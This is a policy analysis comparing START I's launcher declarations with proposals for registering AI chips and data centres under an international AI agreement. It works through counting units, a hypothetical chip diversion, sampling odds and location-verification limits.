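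To find undeclared chips, Scher and Thiergart would track the chips themselves rather than rely on spotting data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record new ones there and track them to a data centre. Searching for secret data centres might work if an agreement covered only very large sites, such as those with more than 50,000 chips, but smaller sites would be too easy to hide. The millions of chips already sold are harder to track. Their owners would have to report them, and intelligence agencies would have to look for any that went unreported.

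*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring organisations with thousands of AI chips to declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. Listing individual chips would be optional, though it would make checking easier. To test whether the declarations were complete, inspectors would trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies would provide separate checks. Satellite images would only supplement these methods, because a state could build a data centre underground or under water.

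*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will be able to train a large AI model across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, an agreement has to cover small data centres too. According to the report, rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but probably could be after five years of serious effort. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the report with seven other proposals. It describes the report's plan as combining a register of chip locations with inspections of chip factories, and using satellites, power monitoring and whistleblowers to look for hidden sites. Seven of the eight proposals include such a register.

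The most detailed text is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its purpose is to stop the development of AI far more capable than people, and it cites START I as a precedent for declaring locations. The two compare as follows:

| | START I | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| First full declaration | Within 30 days of entry into force | Within 120 days |
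| Full updates | Every six months | At least every 90 days |
| Moving a stored item | Notice within 48 hours of arrival | Notice 14 days ahead, and approval |
| Smallest unit listed | A single missile or launcher | A cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Serial numbers | Mobile ICBMs only | Every chip in a listed cluster, where available |
| Items out of use | Generally count until eliminated by agreed procedures | Count until an international body certifies their destruction |

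Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold would exempt nearly all individuals. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, and the connections between them.

The draft would use sales records, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblowers to find undeclared clusters, and would confirm them through challenge inspections. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But an Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory.

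### Feature by feature

| Feature | What it did for launchers | Does that reason hold for chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off date | Made both sides' totals describe the same moment | Yes, and more strongly, because chips move more often |
| Agreed counting unit | Settled what counted, and for how much | Yes, but the unit is invisible from above |
| Site entries | Exposed errors that cancel out in a total, and gave inspectors somewhere to go | Yes, though photographs can test a site's power supply better than its chip count |
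| Coordinates and diagrams | Let analysts match an entry to a photograph | Partly, since large data centres are easy to find anyway |
| Periodic updates | Gave each side a fresh total to check its running records against | Yes, at shorter intervals |
| Event notices | Explained movements that satellites saw, and showed where to look next | Partly, since satellites would rarely see chips move |
| Confidential annexes | Kept coordinates from the public and from other countries | Yes, but companies also fear their competitors |
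| Right to challenge a figure | Led to explanations, displays and inspections | Yes, and it matters more, because photographs settle less |

If sites count their chips on different dates, the register can include the same chips twice. Suppose one site counts its chips on 10 January and ships 5,000 of them on 20 January to a second site, which counts its chips on 30 January. Both counts are right, but the register has 5,000 chips too many. The draft treaty sets a deadline for submitting the register but no common cut-off date for the count. It would need one, and a separate line for chips in transit.

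The counting unit is harder. The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, and one H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The draft also expresses this as speed multiplied by the number of bits:

989 × 16 = 15,824

The two measures give the same answer for an H100 but not necessarily for other chips. Take an invented chip that performs 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers:

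- At 16 bits: 2,500 × 16 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 2.5 H100-equivalents
- At 4 bits: 15,000 × 4 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 3.8 H100-equivalents

The draft's definition seems to allow either answer, so two governments could count the same building and differ by half.

START I separated agreed warhead values from declared missile numbers, and a similar split would solve this kind of problem. An AI agreement could set an agreed performance value for each chip model, while each government declared how many chips it had. For a new model, the parties could use its highest value in any number format, much as START I counted a new missile by the most warheads it had carried in flight tests.

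The minimum size for listing a site determines how long the list is. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size or larger worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 at a hundredth of that size. Only a small fraction of all data centres hold AI chips, but a government would have to check the others to know which ones do.

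The Soviet worry behind START I's rounded coordinates hardly applies to a large commercial building with a street address. A diagram would be more useful than coordinates, especially one marking the computer halls, cooling plant and substations. Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities during construction. At a data centre, inspectors could check for hidden rooms meant for undeclared chips.

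### An invented entry

Suppose the parties have agreed that a chip called model X counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents and an older one, model Y, as one. An entry for a large site might look like this:

| Item | Declared | Shared with |
|---|---|---|
| Date of count | 1 January, 00:00 UTC | Everyone |
| Site | Riverside, Eastford | Everyone |
| Address, coordinates and site diagram | Annex 1 | Governments |
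| Owners | One property company (building), two cloud companies (chips) | Governments |
| Model X, installed | 60,000 chips (150,000 H100-equivalents) | Governments |
| Model Y, installed | 20,000 chips (20,000) | Governments |
| Model X, in storage | 2,000 chips (5,000) | Governments |
| Model Y, failed and awaiting destruction | 400 chips (400) | Governments |
| Total | 82,400 chips (175,400) | Governments |
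| Power capacity for computing equipment | 170 MW | Governments |
| Serial numbers and rack plan | Annex 2 | Inspectors only |

An analyst can check part of this using satellite images. If each model X chip needs 2 kilowatts and each model Y chip needs 1.4, including a share of the power for surrounding equipment, the installed chips need 120 + 28 = 148 MW. That fits within the declared 170 MW. An estimate of capacity based on the cooling plant, if accurate to within a factor of 1.4, would fall between about 121 and 238 MW.

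The analyst could therefore reject a claim that Riverside held 200,000 model X chips, which would need 400 MW, but could not tell 60,000 chips from 50,000. The stored and failed chips use no power, so the analyst could not detect them, just as satellites could not detect missiles in a depot.

### Moving 10,000 chips

Riverside now sends 10,000 model X chips to a second declared site, Hillcrest, under the draft treaty's rules. The table counts model X chips only:

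| Date | Event | Riverside | In transit | Hillcrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Opening declaration | 62,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 February | Notice of the transfer | 62,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 15 February | Chips leave | 52,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 20 February | Chips arrive | 52,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| 1 April | Next update | 52,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

The total stays at 92,000 throughout. With 72 chips to a rack and ten racks to a lorry, the transfer takes 14 lorries. A satellite would be unlikely to photograph any of them, and both buildings look the same afterwards.

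Suppose that 3,000 of the chips go to an undeclared warehouse instead, and the government reports that all 10,000 reached Hillcrest. The notice doesn't reveal the diversion, because 10,000 chips did leave Riverside. The update matches the notice, because the same government wrote both. The imagery doesn't reveal the diversion either, because Hillcrest's model X chips need 74 MW instead of 80, a difference far too small to see. Under START I, a false bomber transfer also needed two consistent entries, but satellites could photograph the aircraft at both bases.

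The draft treaty lets inspectors observe a transfer, which would work if they followed the load to its destination. Inspectors could also pick serial numbers at random from the transfer list and ask to see those chips at Hillcrest. With 3,000 of the 10,000 missing, the chance that a sample of ten includes at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

If only 300 were missing, a sample of ten would reveal the loss about 26 per cent of the time, and a sample of 100 about 95 per cent.

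Sampling would show that chips were missing, but not where they had gone. The missing 3,000 chips are equivalent to 7,500 H100s and need about 6 MW. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW. Below that, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. The 10 MW figure comes from one open-source test, in which a classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than an open-source test, but if a state actively hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

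### Chips are easy to move

Unlike a missile silo, an AI chip is a component that its owner can move, sell, rent out or repair. Critics can fairly argue that a register would cover only the chips that owners chose to declare. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note that the IAEA's early focus on declared facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

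Proposals for an inventory usually start with production and sales records. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the specialised memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. This coverage is impressive for a market not designed for auditing, but a million chips could fill several of the largest data centres.

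Records would work better for new chips than for old ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to one million H100s into China. China's own chip industry is also growing, and records from Chinese factories would provide an independent check on a Chinese declaration only if foreign inspectors could monitor the factories. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as relatively established but not very effective, because smugglers can forge papers and many small resellers handle the chips.

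Serial numbers would let an inventory list individual chips instead of only counting them, which would also help when one building holds many types. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register of owners and locations in less than a year. But a serial-number label is weak evidence that hardware is genuine, because it can be copied. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels to fool inspectors.

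Inspectors can guard against this by switching on the machines and verifying each chip's identity with its built-in cryptographic key. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections established and highly effective, but too costly for routine use.

They also propose random return requests, probably the nearest equivalent to START I's displays of bombers in the open. An authority picks a serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The burden would be small, since data centres already replace failed chips. One American computing centre with 1,056 chips replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. No one has tried the idea for export controls, and it would need a central register first. It might suit American exports to Malaysia or Singapore, but China and the United States seem very unlikely to send each other chips on request.

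### Can a chip report its own location?

On-chip location checks avoid some of this work. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Extra delay can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

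Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version of the Chip Security Act, a bill on location checks.

The method is closer to ready for use against smugglers than against governments. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can send the chip's replies from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart thought that chips secure enough to resist a state were at least two years away. Baker and colleagues are also sceptical, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips.

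Even a perfect version would not have solved the Hillcrest case. If the undeclared warehouse were ten kilometres away, the extra travel time would be about a tenth of a millisecond. If the 3,000 chips were still in their boxes, they would not reply.

### Private owners and commercial secrets

The Soviet government owned its launchers and presumably knew how many it had. Most AI chips belong to companies, and the building, the chips and the computing work may each belong to a different company. A government could therefore unknowingly submit a false declaration if a company had misled it.

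Domestic law can deal with much of this. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply. Some foreign data centres, approved in advance by the US government to receive chips, must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year, though general American export rules don't require such logs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces those rules, is short of staff and technology. Avellar and Grunewald suggest accrediting private auditors to help, but no accreditation system exists yet.

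Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A rival could use a site entry to work out when a company will be able to train its next model, and an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that a list of chips reveals much less than the models and code running on them, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because those governments gave up their own secrets in return for the other side's, whereas a chip declaration would give up a company's secrets for the government's benefit.

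A confidential annex, as in START I, is an established way to keep data from the public, but the other government would still see the data and may have close ties to the company's competitors. The draft treaty would forbid its international body to withhold any information from the United States or China. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could secure a computer together that checks a declaration and releases only the result. Such systems still need development and testing. For military and intelligence sites, the draft allows less intrusive checks, but Scher and colleagues admit that other parties may see this as unfair.

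The speed of change is easier to handle. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 in Memphis roughly quadrupled between January and mid-June 2026, so an entry updated every six months could be badly out of date. Updates every 90 days would help, and companies that track their equipment electronically could report more often. But the draft treaty's requirement to give notice of "any planned transfer" seems too strict. If 0.45 per cent of chips were replaced each year, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450, more than one a day. A more sensible rule would require advance notice only for large transfers and leave routine replacements to the next update.

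### Totals or sites first?

Governments could begin with a table like that of SALT II, giving the number of chips of each model in each country on a common date. It would reveal no locations and few company secrets, and it would force the parties to agree on units and definitions. They could also test it without entering a building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip register to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors check whether recorded stocks and flows add up. For chips, the sum would be:

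Expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − certified destruction

Suppose a country starts with 4 million chips, makes 300,000, imports 1 million, exports 200,000 and destroys 100,000. It should then have 5 million. If it declares 4.6 million, it has 400,000 to explain. Some may be with dealers or in clusters too small to declare, and others may have left the country without paperwork. The declared total doesn't show which explanation is right or give inspectors any locations to check.

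A START-style list of chips by site would give inspectors specific places to visit. It would also show whether a country's chips were in a few huge sites or scattered across thousands of small ones, which affects how quickly it could start a large training run. But the list would need secure handling, inspectors and a body to settle disputes, and every extra line would be another chance for an honest mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade to get from the SALT II table to the START I memorandum.

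Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China start with limited declarations about hardware, then exchange yearly confidential reports, including the locations and capacities of data centres, and only later accept binding limits.

A table of totals seems the better first step for governments that have not yet agreed on what to count, provided that they break it down by model and share enough trade data to test it. The first site list could then cover only data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites have a reasonable chance of finding sites that large unless a government tries very hard to hide them, so a government that left one out would face a real risk of being caught.
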